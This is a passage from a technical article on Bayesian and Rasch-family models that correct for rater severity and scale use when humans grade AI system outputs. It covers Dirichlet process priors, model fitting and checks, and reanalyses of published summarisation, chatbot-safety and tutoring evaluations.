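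If the evaluator knows the groups, such as raters from two agencies, each group can have its own mean severity, much as V-Dem's models pooled experts by main country. Another simple option is a prior with heavier tails than the normal curve, which pulls unusual raters less strongly towards the mean. It is harder to model a pool that may contain groups nobody has identified. An analyst could fit models with two, three and four groups and compare them, or use a Dirichlet process to infer the number of groups from the data.

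### The Dirichlet process

The Dirichlet process is a prior over whole distributions, in this case the distribution of severity among raters. One way to define it is to break a stick of length 1 into pieces, each representing one group's share of the raters:

1. Break off a random fraction of the stick. Its length is the share of the first group.
2. Break off a random fraction of what remains for the second group, and continue in the same way forever.
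3. Give each group a severity drawn from a base distribution, such as a normal distribution.

Each fraction is drawn independently from a Beta(1, M) distribution, which has mean 1 / (1 + M), where M is called the concentration. When M is 1, each fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so on average half of the remaining stick breaks off each time. The expected shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, although the shares in any one draw can differ greatly from these averages.

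There are infinitely many pieces, but a finite pool of raters can occupy only some of them. To see how many, imagine assigning the raters one at a time. The first rater starts a group. Each later rater joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one with probability M / (M + number of raters already assigned). With M equal to 1, the chances of a new group are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and adding them up gives the expected number of groups:

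1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 3.3

For 100 raters, the sum is about 5.2. (The approximation in Kottas, Müller and Quintana's *Nonparametric Bayesian Modeling for Multivariate Ordinal Data* (2004), M × ln((M + n) / M) for n raters, gives somewhat lower values of 2.8 and 4.6.)

| Concentration M | Chance that two raters share a group | Expected groups, 15 raters | Expected groups, 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
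| 0.5 | 67% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 33% | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 17% | 7.3 | 15.7 |

The prior therefore favors some numbers of groups over others. With M equal to 1, the prior probability that all raters belong to a single group is only 1 in 15 for 15 raters and 1 in 100 for 100 raters. If a model then estimates three groups among 15 raters, that number may come almost entirely from the prior rather than the data.

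Analysts often give M its own prior, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Muthukumarana and Swartz, in *Bayesian Analysis of Ordinal Survey Data using the Dirichlet Process*, analysed 75 students' answers to 15 questions about a statistics course. Their prior allowed M to range from 0.4 to 10. For 75 people, the expected number of groups before anyone answers a question is about 3 at the lower limit and 22 at the upper. After analysing the answers, they found about 10 groups on average, with anything from 3 to 18 roughly equally likely, so the data had narrowed the range only slightly.

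The Pitman–Yor process adds a second parameter, the discount, which makes small groups more common. With M equal to 1, raising the discount from 0 to 0.25 increases the expected number of groups from 3.3 to 4.8 for 15 raters and from 5.2 to 10.0 for 100. The process may suit a large crowdsourced pool in which most raters behave in a few common ways and some are unlike anyone else.

A plain Dirichlet process gives all raters in a group the same severity. A Dirichlet process mixture is more realistic because it lets raters vary around the centre of their group. But a mixture also uses several components to fit a smooth, skewed distribution with no distinct groups, so the number of components isn't necessarily the number of rater types.

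### What the flexible prior describes

Researchers have used these priors for different parts of a grading model, and a gain in one part says little about another.

Mignemi and Manolopoulou (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*, use one Dirichlet process mixture for the raters' severity and reliability and a separate one for quality. Each score is the sum of a response's quality, the rater's bias and a random error whose typical size depends on the rater. The two mixtures are independent, so there can be groups of raters without groups of responses, or the reverse. For ordered grades, cutpoints common to all raters divide this sum into grades, so a group of raters can be unusually harsh or erratic but can't have its own spacing between cutpoints.

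Muthukumarana and Swartz come closer to modeling centrality by placing a Dirichlet process prior on both a shift, which they call disposition, and a stretch, which they call extremism. They fix the cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, assuming that people form a continuous judgment and round it to the nearest whole number.

In the course survey, this model and Rossi and colleagues' shift-and-stretch model gave similar results. The estimated score for the instructor's teaching ability was 4.52 with the Dirichlet process and 4.38 with the older model, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. One student's answers averaged 2.06, compared with 3.89 for the whole class, but the model estimated the student's disposition at only −0.30, treating most of the gap as a real opinion of the course. Because the data covered only one course, there was no way to check whether this student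 was equally negative about other courses.

Savitsky and Dalal (2014) place a related prior, based on the Poisson–Dirichlet process, jointly on the rater-specific parameters. They used the resulting clusters to identify types of rating behaviour and learning among hundreds of people who scored the importance of research goals for preventing suicide. A pool of this size is much better suited to finding groups of raters than a panel of 15.

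*Dependent Dirichlet Process Rating Model (DDP-RM)* (Fujimoto and Karabatsos, 2012) applies an infinite mixture to the thresholds. Its raters are people answering a questionnaire about themselves, so there are no shared responses to grade. In a simulation with 3,000 people and 10 questions, everyone had the same thresholds except on one question, where the upper threshold was 0 for half the people and 2 for the other half. For that question, the estimated distribution correctly had one peak for the lower threshold and two peaks, near 0 and 2, for the upper one.

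Fujimoto and Karabatsos also analysed 316 students' answers to 24 questions about verbal aggression. For 21 of the questions, the threshold distributions had a single peak. The new model predicted the answers better than seven others, but the smallest margin was 49 units on a measure summed over 7,584 answers, or less than 0.01 per answer. The model can show that people use a question's scale in two different ways. But it assigns a set of thresholds separately to each answer, so it doesn't give each person one lasting set that could be used to correct their other grades.

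Kottas and colleagues put the mixture on the latent responses, the continuous perceptions behind a whole panel's grades. They argue that the analyst can then fix the cutpoints without losing generality. With two raters and a five-point scale, there are 25 possible pairs of grades, and fixed cutpoints divide the plane of latent responses into 25 boxes, one for each pair. Placing a narrow normal distribution inside each box, weighted by the probability of that pair, reproduces any pattern of grades as closely as desired, including one where the raters agree about very good and very bad AI outputs but not about those in between.

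Despite this argument, personal cutpoints are still needed to separate severity from quality. A harsh rater with high cutpoints gives the same grades as a rater with ordinary cutpoints who perceives everything as worse, and a model of the joint pattern doesn't have to distinguish them. To estimate quality, the model has to connect all the raters' perceptions of a response to one shared value, and the spacing of each rater's cutpoints then affects the estimate. The full approach also becomes unwieldy as the panel grows, because 15 raters using a five-point scale can produce about 30 billion combinations of grades.

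### How much the flexible priors helped in simulations

Mignemi and Manolopoulou compared three versions of their model. The first had normal distributions for both quality and severity, the second a flexible distribution for quality only, and the third flexible distributions for quality and for the raters. They simulated 100 raters and 500 subjects. Each subject received two or four ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, so each rater gave an average of only 10 or 20. The table shows the typical error in estimated quality, in points on that scale, across ten datasets for each case.

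| Groups of subjects and of raters | Ratings per subject | Both normal | Flexible quality | Both flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2.123 | 2.127 | 2.123 |
| One | 4 | 1.442 | 1.441 | 1.439 |
| Two | 2 | 2.346 | 2.308 | 2.327 |
| Two | 4 | 1.512 | 1.474 | 1.466 |
| Three | 2 | 2.497 | 2.347 | 2.439 |
| Three | 4 | 1.817 | 1.593 | 1.527 |

When there was only one group of each kind, the three versions performed about equally, so the flexibility did almost no harm. When there were several groups, most of the improvement came from the flexible distribution of quality. With three groups and four ratings per subject, it accounted for 0.224 of the total reduction of 0.290. Adding the flexible rater distribution helped a little when subjects had four ratings but made the estimates slightly worse when they had two.

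The estimates of severity followed the same pattern. With three groups and four ratings, the error fell from 1.384 to 1.088 when only quality was flexible, and to 0.996 when both were. With two ratings, it fell from 1.892 to 1.700 when only quality was flexible, but only to 1.774 when both were. Better estimates of quality improve the estimates of severity because they make it clearer whether a rater's low scores went to weak work.

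The pooling formula may explain why the raters' distribution mattered so little. In the two-group case, the groups' average biases were −5 and 5 points, and the standard deviation across all raters was 5.7. Even with 10 ratings per rater, the typical error in estimated severity was about 1.6 points. A normal prior would then put more than 90% of the weight on a rater's own data, so a better prior would change the estimates little. Accounting for groups should matter more when the error in estimated severity is larger relative to the differences among raters.

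Grades on a short scale contain less information, so priors have more influence. Mignemi and Manolopoulou converted the two-group data to four grades, with boundaries at 35, 50 and 75, and compared the normal model with the fully flexible one. The errors are again in points on the original scale.

| Estimated quantity | Two ratings, normal | Two ratings, flexible | Four ratings, normal | Four ratings, flexible |
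|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6.33 | 4.85 | 5.00 | 3.68 |
| Severity | 3.20 | 2.90 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

The error in the quality estimates fell by 23% with two ratings per subject and by 26% with four. These gains are large, but the setting was favourable. All the simulated raters had the same three cutpoints, as the model assumed, and the analysis fixed two of them at their true values. Fixing two cutpoints is a legitimate way to set the scale's zero and unit, but it left only one to estimate for the entire pool, whereas a model with personal cutpoints would have had 300 to estimate. The results therefore don't show how well the method handles centrality.

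This comparison also does not separate the two sources of improvement, because it leaves out the version with flexible quality and normal raters. The flexible quality distribution probably accounts for most of the gain. The error in severity fell by only about 9%, and the simulated subjects were a poor match for a normal curve. About 70% of them came from a group centred on 39 and 30% from a group centred on 76. A single normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is centred on 50, where there were few subjects.

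The choice of distribution matters because a grade only places a subject's quality within a range. If the analyst knows that a subject's quality is below 35, the expected quality is about 31 under the true two-group distribution but about 25 under the single normal distribution. More raters can make the grade more certain without showing where in the range the subject lies.

Responses from a mix of strong and weak AI systems may also form separate peaks in the distribution of quality. The evaluator has the advantage over an examiner of knowing which system produced each response, so giving each system its own mean quality may capture much of the same structure without a Dirichlet process. A flexible distribution would still be useful if one system's responses were mostly excellent but occasionally terrible.

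### Looking for groups among real raters

Mignemi and Manolopoulou also analysed a sample of 700 student essays from Slovenia's national school-leaving exam. A pool of 152 teachers graded the essays, with two teachers independently grading each one on a scale up to 50. The standard deviation of teacher severity was about 2.3 points, compared with 5.7 for student ability. But the analysis found no separate groups of teachers, so a normal distribution of severity may well be adequate for a large pool of trained raters like this one.

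That doesn't rule out a small group of unusually harsh teachers. Each teacher had graded only about nine essays, and the random error in a single grade was about 3.7 points, so a few harsh teachers would be hard to distinguish from a few who gave low grades by chance. Mignemi and Manolopoulou cite earlier work in which the distribution of rater severity had more than one peak.

The same data show that the number of groups can depend on the grading scale. The analysis divided the students into four groups using the original scores, but into two after Mignemi and Manolopoulou collapsed those scores into four grades.

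The models' predictive performance isn't clear evidence for rater groups either. The fully flexible model predicted best with both the original scores and the four grades, even though it found only one group of teachers. With four grades, it beat the fully normal model by 17.5 points on WAIC, an estimate of prediction error. The version with flexible quality and normal raters came last, 81.6 points behind the fully normal model. If making each part flexible improved prediction on its own, the version with only flexible quality should not have come last.

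### Groups with their own cutpoints

Grouping raters could be most useful for cutpoints, because assigning a rater to a group is easier than estimating that rater's own cutpoints. On a five-point scale each rater has four cutpoints, so a pool of 15 raters has 60. If the raters fall into three groups that each share one set of cutpoints, the model estimates only 12 cutpoints, plus each rater's group membership.

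Rater P from the earlier examples has cutpoints at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and rater Q has outer cutpoints at −2.5 and 2.5. Twenty grades are too few to estimate all four of either rater's cutpoints well. But if the analyst knows that every rater resembles either P or Q and that all the responses have a quality of 1, 20 grades typically favour the correct group by about 65 to 1 for a rater like Q and about 400 to 1 for a rater like P. With five grades, the typical odds are only about 3 to 1 for a rater like Q and 4 to 1 for a rater like P.

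Once the model has identified a group, it can combine the members' grades. Pooling 20 grades from each of five raters with P's cutpoints would reduce the standard error from 0.29 to 0.13 for the cutpoint between 4 and 5, and from 1.00 to 0.45 for the cutpoint between 1 and 2. These are best cases, because a real model has to estimate the groups' cutpoints and the responses' quality from the same grades, and some raters won't fit neatly into any group.

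The measured gains described above don't test this idea directly. Mignemi and Manolopoulou's raters all had the same cutpoints. Muthukumarana and Swartz wanted to let the cutpoints vary, but their sampler didn't converge. Fujimoto and Karabatsos found groups with different thresholds, but their data came from questionnaires, which had no shared responses whose quality the model could estimate.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* comes closer, giving each rater their own step thresholds and placing a Dirichlet or Pitman–Yor process mixture on quality. But its main version gives the raters' parameters independent priors, so raters with similar thresholds don't form groups. The paper treats a joint population model for raters as an extension. The flexible prior on quality can improve the estimated distribution of quality, which is where most of the measurable gain came from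 in Mignemi and Manolopoulou's simulations with continuous scores.

The V-Dem simulations, which used normal priors, therefore remain the more direct evidence for personal cutpoints on shared material. With 15 raters, a sensible starting point is a normal prior for overall severity and a narrower one for each rater's deviations at individual cutpoints. A Dirichlet process is more attractive with hundreds of raters, especially if many have given too few grades to estimate their own cutpoints but enough to show which other raters they grade like.

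## Fitting the model and checking it

Joint maximum likelihood, the usual method in Linacre's Facets program, finds the qualities, severities and thresholds that together make the observed grades most probable. Winsteps' *Estimation considerations* lists the steps:

1. Give every parameter a reasonable starting value. Facets gets these from a quick normal-curve approximation.
2. Update each parameter as if the current values of all the others were correct. If a rater's grades are lower than the model predicts, that rater's severity goes up.
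3. Repeat with the updated values until no parameter changes by more than a set limit.

A response that gets only 5s has no finite quality estimate, because raising the estimate always brings the expected total closer to the observed total but never makes them equal. In the German essay exam, 18 of the 307 writers received the lowest or the highest grade on every criterion, according to Eckes's Council of Europe chapter. The share could be much larger in an evaluation of strong AI systems.

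### Bias with few grades per response

Joint maximum likelihood exaggerates differences when each response has few grades. Suppose two raters pass or fail many responses, and one rater is one logit harsher. When only one of them passes a response, the lenient rater is the one who passed it in 73% of cases, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. The method places every such response halfway between the two severities, where the expected total is one pass. Each rater's severity is then half the severity difference away from the response, so the estimated difference has to be 2 logits to reproduce the 73%.

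Grading more responses doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown quality to estimate. *Item Response Theory* (2021) attributes the problem to the number of parameters growing as fast as the sample. The estimates can converge on the true values only if the number of grades per response grows too. With m grades per response, the method exaggerates differences by a factor of roughly m / (m − 1), which is 2 for two grades, 1.2 for six and 1.05 for twenty.

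A uniform stretch leaves the systems in the same order but enlarges the gaps between them. Facets doesn't correct for this bias. According to Winsteps, the bias is almost always smaller than the standard error, which is more reassuring for long exams than for AI responses with two grades each. To measure the bias, an analyst can simulate at least 10 datasets from the estimates (100 would be better), refit the model to each, and plot the average new estimates against the original ones. If the slope is 1.2, the analyst divides the original estimates by 1.2.

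Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by assuming a distribution of quality and averaging over it, so new responses add no parameters. The R package on CRAN offers both methods, and its recommended workflow starts with the marginal one. Linacre objects that software for the alternatives usually merges all facets but one into a single "person" facet, which limits the possible designs and distorts most estimates.

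### Drawing from the posterior

Bayesian software generates thousands of draws. Each draw is a complete set of qualities, severities and cutpoints, and sets that agree well with the grades and the prior turn up more often. One way to generate them is latent-variable augmentation, which fills in the perceived quality behind every grade. Mignemi and Manolopoulou use it with cutpoints common to all raters. With personal cutpoints and random errors of standard deviation 1, one round goes like this:

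1. For each grade, draw a perceived quality from a normal curve centred on the response's current quality, but only from the range between the rater's cutpoints for that grade.
2. Draw each response's quality given the perceived qualities. If the prior is a standard normal curve and two raters' perceived qualities are 0.8 and 1.2, the new value comes from a normal curve with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.58.
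3. Draw each of the rater's cutpoints from the gap between the highest perceived quality that got the lower grade and the lowest that got the higher grade.
4. Update the means and spreads of the priors.

The third step keeps the cutpoints in order, but it can be slow because a cutpoint may be able to move only slightly in each round. If the highest perceived quality among a rater's 3s is 0.42 and the lowest among the 4s is 0.47, the new cutpoint has to fall between those two values. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method used in the free program Stan, moves all the parameters together and usually needs far fewer rounds. Uto and Ueno publish Stan code for their generalised model. In Stan, the analyst can keep the cutpoints in order by estimating the logarithm of each gap between adjacent cutpoints, since any value of the logarithm gives a positive gap.

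Draws can also differ in where zero falls on the scale. In one draw, the average severity might be 0.3 and system A's quality 1.2. In another, they might be −0.2 and 0.7. In both, A is 0.9 above the average rater's standard, so the analyst subtracts each draw's average severity from all the severities and qualities in that draw. Without this step, A's quality looks more uncertain than it is. The subtraction doesn't change the difference between two systems.

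To check that the sampler has converged, analysts run several chains from different starting points and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. The usual statistic, R-hat, should be close to 1. Uto and Ueno's values were all below 1.1. Flexible models take longer to run. For about 1,400 essay scores, Mignemi and Manolopoulou's normal model took 180 minutes and their fully flexible model took 355.

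### Sampling with a Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process has infinitely many groups, so the sampler needs a limit. Mignemi and Manolopoulou allow at most 25 groups and give the last one all the remaining probability. After 24 stick-breaking steps, the remainder is on average (M / (1 + M))²⁴, where M is the concentration. That is negligible when M is 1, 1.3% when M is 5, and 10% when M is 10. If the last few groups contain raters in many draws, the limit is too low.

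Group numbers can also switch between draws, because renumbering the groups doesn't change how well the model fits the grades. Suppose group 1 has a severity of 1.5 and group 2 a severity of 0 in half the draws, and the reverse in the other half. Averaging by group number gives 0.75 for both, which describes neither group. Renumbering doesn't affect each rater's own severity or the share of draws in which two raters belong to the same group. Mignemi and Manolopoulou use these shares to show which raters cluster together.

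The concentration, M, needs a separate check. In the analysis of 152 teachers, its 95% interval ran from 0.19 to 5.2. The expected number of groups of teachers under the prior is about 2 at the lower value and 18 at the upper. An analyst can refit the model with M fixed at 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. If the number of groups changes with M but the difference between the systems hardly does, it is safe to report the difference but not the number of groups.

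### A model for comparing two systems

The pseudocode below describes a cumulative probit model for grades from 1 to 5. Each rater has an overall severity and their own gaps between cutpoints, and both are partially pooled.

```
PRIORS
  system[s]     ~ Normal(0, 2)                  each system
  prompt[p]     ~ Normal(0, sd_prompt)          each prompt
  quality[i]    ~ Normal(system[s] + prompt[p], sd_response)

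each response i
  severity[j]   ~ Normal(0, sd_severity)        each rater
  typical[k]    ~ Normal(0, 0.5)                k = 1, 2, 3
  log_gap[j,k]  ~ Normal(typical[k], sd_gap)    each rater, each gap
  each sd       ~ positive half of Normal(0, 1); narrower for sd_gap

CUTPOINTS OF RATER j
  steps  = 0, followed by the running totals of exp(log_gap[j,k])
  cut[j] = severity[j] + steps - mean(steps)

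GRADES
  P(rater j grades response i above k) = Φ(quality[i] - cut[j,k])

COMPARISON
  generate 4,000 draws from the posterior
  in each draw: difference = system[A] - system[B]
  report the mean difference, its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles,
  and the share of draws in which it is above 0
```

The last block carries the uncertainty about severity into the result. Each draw has its own severities, and in draws where A's raters are harsher, A's quality is higher to compensate. The difference between the systems therefore varies more across draws.

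Analysts leave out this uncertainty if they estimate severities, subtract them from the grades, and then compare the systems as if the severities were known. In the earlier example, two raters share ten responses of quality 1. Suppose one also grades 200 such responses from system A and the other grades 200 from system B. An estimated lead of 0.5 logits for A has a margin of ±0.22 if the severities are treated as known, so A appears almost certain to be better. Including the uncertainty about severity widens the margin to ±1.02 and lowers the probability that A is better to about 83%.

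The same applies to results in grade units. Kurz (2021), in *Notes on the Bayesian cumulative probit*, computes the mean grade within each draw before summarising the draws. To compare two systems, the analyst would, in each draw, calculate the mean grade that a rater with average cutpoints would give each system and subtract one from the other.

### Finding erratic raters

Infit and outfit measure how far a rater's grades stray from the Rasch model's predictions. For each grade x, the model gives an expected grade e and a variance w. The formulas are:

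z = (x − e) / √w

outfit = the average of z² over the rater's grades

infit = the sum of (x − e)² divided by the sum of w

Infit and outfit should both be about 1. Higher values mean that the rater's grades are more erratic than the model predicts. A few very surprising grades can raise outfit sharply. Suppose a rater of average severity gives a 2 to a response of quality 3, for which the model predicts a mean grade of 4.79 with a variance of 0.20. That grade has a z² of about 39. If the rater's other 99 grades are for responses of quality 1 and vary as much as the model predicts, outfit is 1.38 but infit is only 1.10. A high outfit with a normal infit is a reason to look for individual mistakes, such as a grade entered for the wrong response.

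Linacre treats infit values from 0.5 to 1.5 as useful, and other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3. Among Eckes's 18 essay raters, infit ranged from 0.75 to 1.39. For the data as a whole, Linacre's rule is that at most about 5% of grades should have a z beyond ±2 and at most 1% beyond ±3. Eckes found 5.1% and 0.2%.

Fixed ranges for infit work poorly for raters who have given few grades. When a rater gives 20 grades to responses of quality 0, infit has a standard deviation of about 0.28 by chance alone, so an ordinary rater will often fall outside 0.7 to 1.3. Eckes mentions a proposal to set the limits by bootstrapping instead.

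Values below 1 can indicate centrality, or raters copying each other, but they are a weak signal. Suppose a rater's outer thresholds are at −2.5 and 2.5 and everyone else's are at −1.5 and 1.5. That rater gives far fewer 1s and 5s, but has an expected infit of 0.75 on responses of quality 0 and still passes both customary tests.

### When to merge grades

Eckes also checks the scale itself. The average quality of the responses given each grade should rise from one grade to the next, the outfit for each grade should be no higher than 2, and the step thresholds should be in order. The essay scale met all three criteria, and average quality rose across its four grades from −4.13 to −1.19, 1.60 and 4.29.

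Disordered thresholds alone are a weak reason to merge adjacent grades. Even if 3 is never the most likely grade, responses graded 3 can still be better on average than those graded 2 and worse than those graded 4, so the grade is informative. Sometimes the thresholds are disordered only because few responses received that grade.

The case for merging two grades is stronger if average quality doesn't rise from one to the next, or if raters can't explain the difference between them. Merging 4s and 5s makes strong systems harder to compare, because most of the information about them is in that distinction. If the analyst does merge grades, comparing the systems with and without the merge shows whether the ranking depends on it.

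### Comparing simulated and real grades

A posterior predictive check uses the fitted model to simulate new grades and compares them with the real ones. For each draw, the analyst simulates a grade for every response that a rater graded and counts the 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s. The real counts should fall within the range of the simulated ones.

Doing this rater by rater matters because opposite habits can cancel out when grades are combined. Suppose the central rater Q from the earlier examples grades 100 responses in a pool where most raters resemble P. A severity-only model would simulate between about 20 and 38 extreme grades (1s and 5s) from Q, who gives only about 8. If another rater gave more extreme grades than the model predicts, the combined histogram could still match the simulated one.

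The check is much easier to pass for a model with free cutpoints, because four cutpoints can match almost any distribution of five grades. Such a model can pass even if it describes a careless rater as one who favors the middle grades. A better check uses a pattern the cutpoints can't fit directly, such as how often two raters differ by two or more grades on the same response.

### Predicting held-out grades

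Extra parameters always make it easier to match the grades a model was fitted to, so analysts compare models by how well they predict grades that weren't used in the fitting. In cross-validation, analysts leave out some grades, fit the model to the rest and predict the ones they left out. WAIC estimates the same kind of prediction error from a single fit by adding a penalty for flexibility, and lower values are better.

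Uto and Ueno's generalised model had a WAIC of 11,385 on the students' essay grades. Removing the consistency parameter raised it by 16, and giving all raters the same thresholds raised it by 108. Separate thresholds for each rater therefore improved prediction much more than the consistency parameter did.

The analyst's choice of which grades to hold out affects the comparison between shift-only, free-cutpoint and nonparametric models. If every rater still has plenty of grades in the training data, the prior hardly affects the predictions, so a Dirichlet process is unlikely to improve them much. A fairer test trains on only five grades from some of the raters and predicts their remaining grades.

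WAIC can also be unreliable. For the Slovenian essays, Mignemi and Manolopoulou report a WAIC of 67,159 for the model with flexible quality only and 168,702 for the normal model, but the order reversed when they reduced the same scores to four grades. The second figure is about 120 per score, whereas a normal curve with the random error they estimated should give about 5.5, so differences between the original totals are hard to interpret. Dividing WAIC by the number of scores and comparing the result with the value for simple guessing can quickly reveal such problems.

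Even a reliable improvement in prediction doesn't prove that the quality estimates are more accurate. In one of Uto and Ueno's simulations, 20% of the raters graded inconsistently and used only a few grades. The generalised model almost always had the best WAIC, but the version with common thresholds estimated ability with slightly less error (0.148 compared with 0.151).

The goals of predicting grades and estimating quality can diverge much further. In the earlier example with disconnected raters, sets of estimates that ranked the systems differently predicted the same grades. If all the raters favour long answers, a model that counts length as part of quality will predict grades better but estimate quality worse.

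### A recovery test

A simulation can test the estimates directly, because the analyst knows the true values:

1. Keep the study's own assignment table, which lists who graded which response.
2. Choose true values for the systems, responses and raters, for instance from one posterior draw. Set the gap between the systems to the smallest difference that would matter.
3. Simulate a grade for every row of the table.
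4. Refit the model and record the ranking of the systems, the estimated gap and its 95% interval.
5. Repeat with new simulated grades, ideally 100 times or more.

About 95% of the intervals should contain the true gap. If far fewer do, the model's intervals are too narrow. The analyst should also rank the systems by their raw means in each simulation to see whether the model's ranking is more accurate.

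In the example with ten shared responses and a true gap of 0.5, the model would put the systems in the right order about 83% of the time. With 50, it would do so about 97% of the time. If A's rater were one logit harsher than B's, the raw means would almost always put B first. An evaluator who runs this test before grading begins can still add shared responses. The CRAN package includes functions for simulating grades and assessing recovery.

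Simulating grades from the same model that the analyst refits tests only the design and the software. Real raters may break the model's assumptions, so a second round of simulations should break them too. The analyst could give each simulated rater separate cutpoints and refit a severity-only model, or make a few raters much harsher than is likely under the normal prior and assign them mostly to one system. If the refit no longer recovers the system ranking used in the simulation, the result depends on an assumption that the analyst needs to check against the real grades.

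## What adjustment has changed in evaluations of AI systems

In a real evaluation, unlike a simulation, nobody knows the true ranking of the systems, so it is much easier to show that an adjustment changed the ranking than to show that it made the ranking more accurate. The largest change so far comes from OpenAI's summarisation data.

### The summarisation systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings by 15 raters. The 19 sources of summaries were human writers, the first three sentences of each article, and 17 versions of language models. Some models had only general pretraining, and others had learned from example summaries. Four had further training with human feedback, which rewards a model for summaries that a reward model scores highly.

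T5, which was trained on example summaries, ranked first among the language models by the raw means of the four criteria. Its mean fell between those of the human-written summaries and the three-sentence extracts. A model trained on summaries from the same collection of news articles ranked second, and a model trained with human feedback ranked third.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a partial credit model with no rater terms, and the human-feedback model rose to just below T5. They next fitted a many-facet Rasch model that estimated a severity and separate thresholds for each rater. Two human-feedback models now ranked above T5, the news-trained model and the human-written summaries. Models with only pretraining stayed near the bottom throughout.

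They explain that raw means favour systems with lenient raters. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also showed strong centrality, and the winning system's raters, including rater 10, appeared severe and central.

This explanation is doubtful for two reasons. First, most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater who does this lowers every system's mean by a similar amount, so severity alone should hardly change the order. Second, the human-feedback model had already moved up one place under the partial credit model, which doesn't correct for raters, so part of the change must have another cause. Possible causes include the conversion from grades to logits and the rounding of average grades that the partial credit model required.

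### Nineteen fits, nineteen zero points

A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system, so each fit has its own zero point, usually the average severity of its raters. The estimated qualities of different systems are then comparable only if the raters in each fit are equally severe on average.

Suppose systems A and B both have a quality of 1. Raters Y and Z grade A, and raters X and Y grade B. The table shows the estimates that two separate fits would produce.

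| | On a common scale | In A's fit | In B's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of rater X | −1 | – | −0.5 |
| Severity of rater Y | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Severity of rater Z | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Quality of system A | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Quality of system B | 1 | – | 1.5 |

B appears to be one logit better because its raters are one logit more lenient on average, which is the distortion the adjustment was supposed to remove. Rater Y also seems lenient towards A and harsh towards B, even though Y's severity is the same for both. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same rater's severity varied considerably from system to system. Some of that variation may be real, but shifting zero points and small samples would also produce it.

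The same constraint undermines the explanation for the winner. If severities average zero in every fit, one system's raters can't be estimated as harsher on average than another's. Rater 10's high severity in the winning system's fit means only that rater 10 was harsher than the other raters in that fit. Setting average quality to zero instead wouldn't help, because all 19 systems would then have the same average quality.

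If the same 15 raters graded every system and their severities didn't change, the 19 zero points would be the same. Even then, the units might differ, because distances in logits are larger when raters are more consistent. Across the systems, the internal consistency of the four criteria ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 (1 is perfect). Since most grades were near the top of the scale, a system with more consistent grades could get a higher average in logits without being better.

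Separate fits also leave little data for each rater. The ratings average about 330 per system, or 22 per rater if all 15 took part. Each fit has to estimate a severity and five free thresholds for every rater from these ratings, even though most raters seldom used the lower grades. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, which also increases when the thresholds are poorly estimated. They acknowledge that many estimates may be noisy.

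### What a linked reanalysis would need

A linked analysis would fit all 19 systems together, giving each rater the same severity and thresholds across systems. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* shows that a joint fit of this size is feasible. Its model of human ratings covers 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, with eight raters and four criteria, though it uses the same thresholds for all raters. The paper studies which summaries are hard to judge and doesn't compare the systems' rankings before and after adjustment.

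The version with the system as a facet may have failed because each summary belongs to only one system. If every summary has its own quality term, adding 1 to a system's term and subtracting 1 from the quality of all its summaries leaves every prediction unchanged. The analyst can avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the system term and averaging the estimated qualities of each system's summaries, or by using a prior that centres those qualities on a system mean.

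The raters must also have rated some of the same summaries. The 371 summaries with at least two raters could link the raters' scales if they connect the whole panel. The analyst could then refit the joint model without rater 10 and calculate how often each system ranks first across the posterior draws.

Until someone does this, the reanalysis shows that the ranking depends on the method, and it gives no reason to think the human-feedback models wrote better summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept and want them corroborated in a larger sample with more criteria.

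### When every rater grades every response

In two other many-facet analyses, every rater graded every response. Correcting for severity can't change the order of the responses in such a design, because a response's estimated quality depends only on its total score and on who graded it, and every response has the same raters.

Niu and colleagues drew their five raters and 100 conversations at random from DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. DICES has 123 raters, balanced by gender and ethnicity. The analysis used six questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

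The raters' severity spanned 2.49 logits, but each rater was self-consistent, with infit between 0.89 and 1.16. Pairs of raters gave the same answer in only 28% to 63% of cases. The scale also had a fault, because "unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm. Niu and colleagues suggest defining it more clearly or using only yes and no.

The study reports no adjusted ranking because it evaluated only one chatbot. The spread in rater severity would matter if each conversation had only one rater. A chatbot whose conversations went to rater 5, who reported the least harm, would then look much safer than one whose conversations went to rater 4.

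Whether to remove such differences depends partly on values. DICES includes ratings from a diverse group recruited to capture different views of safety, and Niu and colleagues argue that the disagreement may be legitimate. Adjusting everyone to the average of five randomly selected people would make that average the standard for harm. The six questions also didn't measure a single quality, so one harm score per conversation may hide differences between kinds of harm.

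Two experts hardly differed in severity when they graded answers from CodeHelp, an AI tutor for programming students. Shin, Li and colleagues report the study in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*. The experts graded 249 exchanges from a university C++ course, marking whether each answer met five criteria, such as identifying the student's mistake and giving accurate guidance. They had trained together and compared their grades on 20 exchanges, and they met again halfway through.

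The two experts' estimated severities were −0.036 and 0.036 logits. The more lenient expert had a 51.8% chance of accepting an answer that the other had a 50% chance of accepting. Adjusting for severity would barely have changed the results even if each expert had graded only half of the exchanges.

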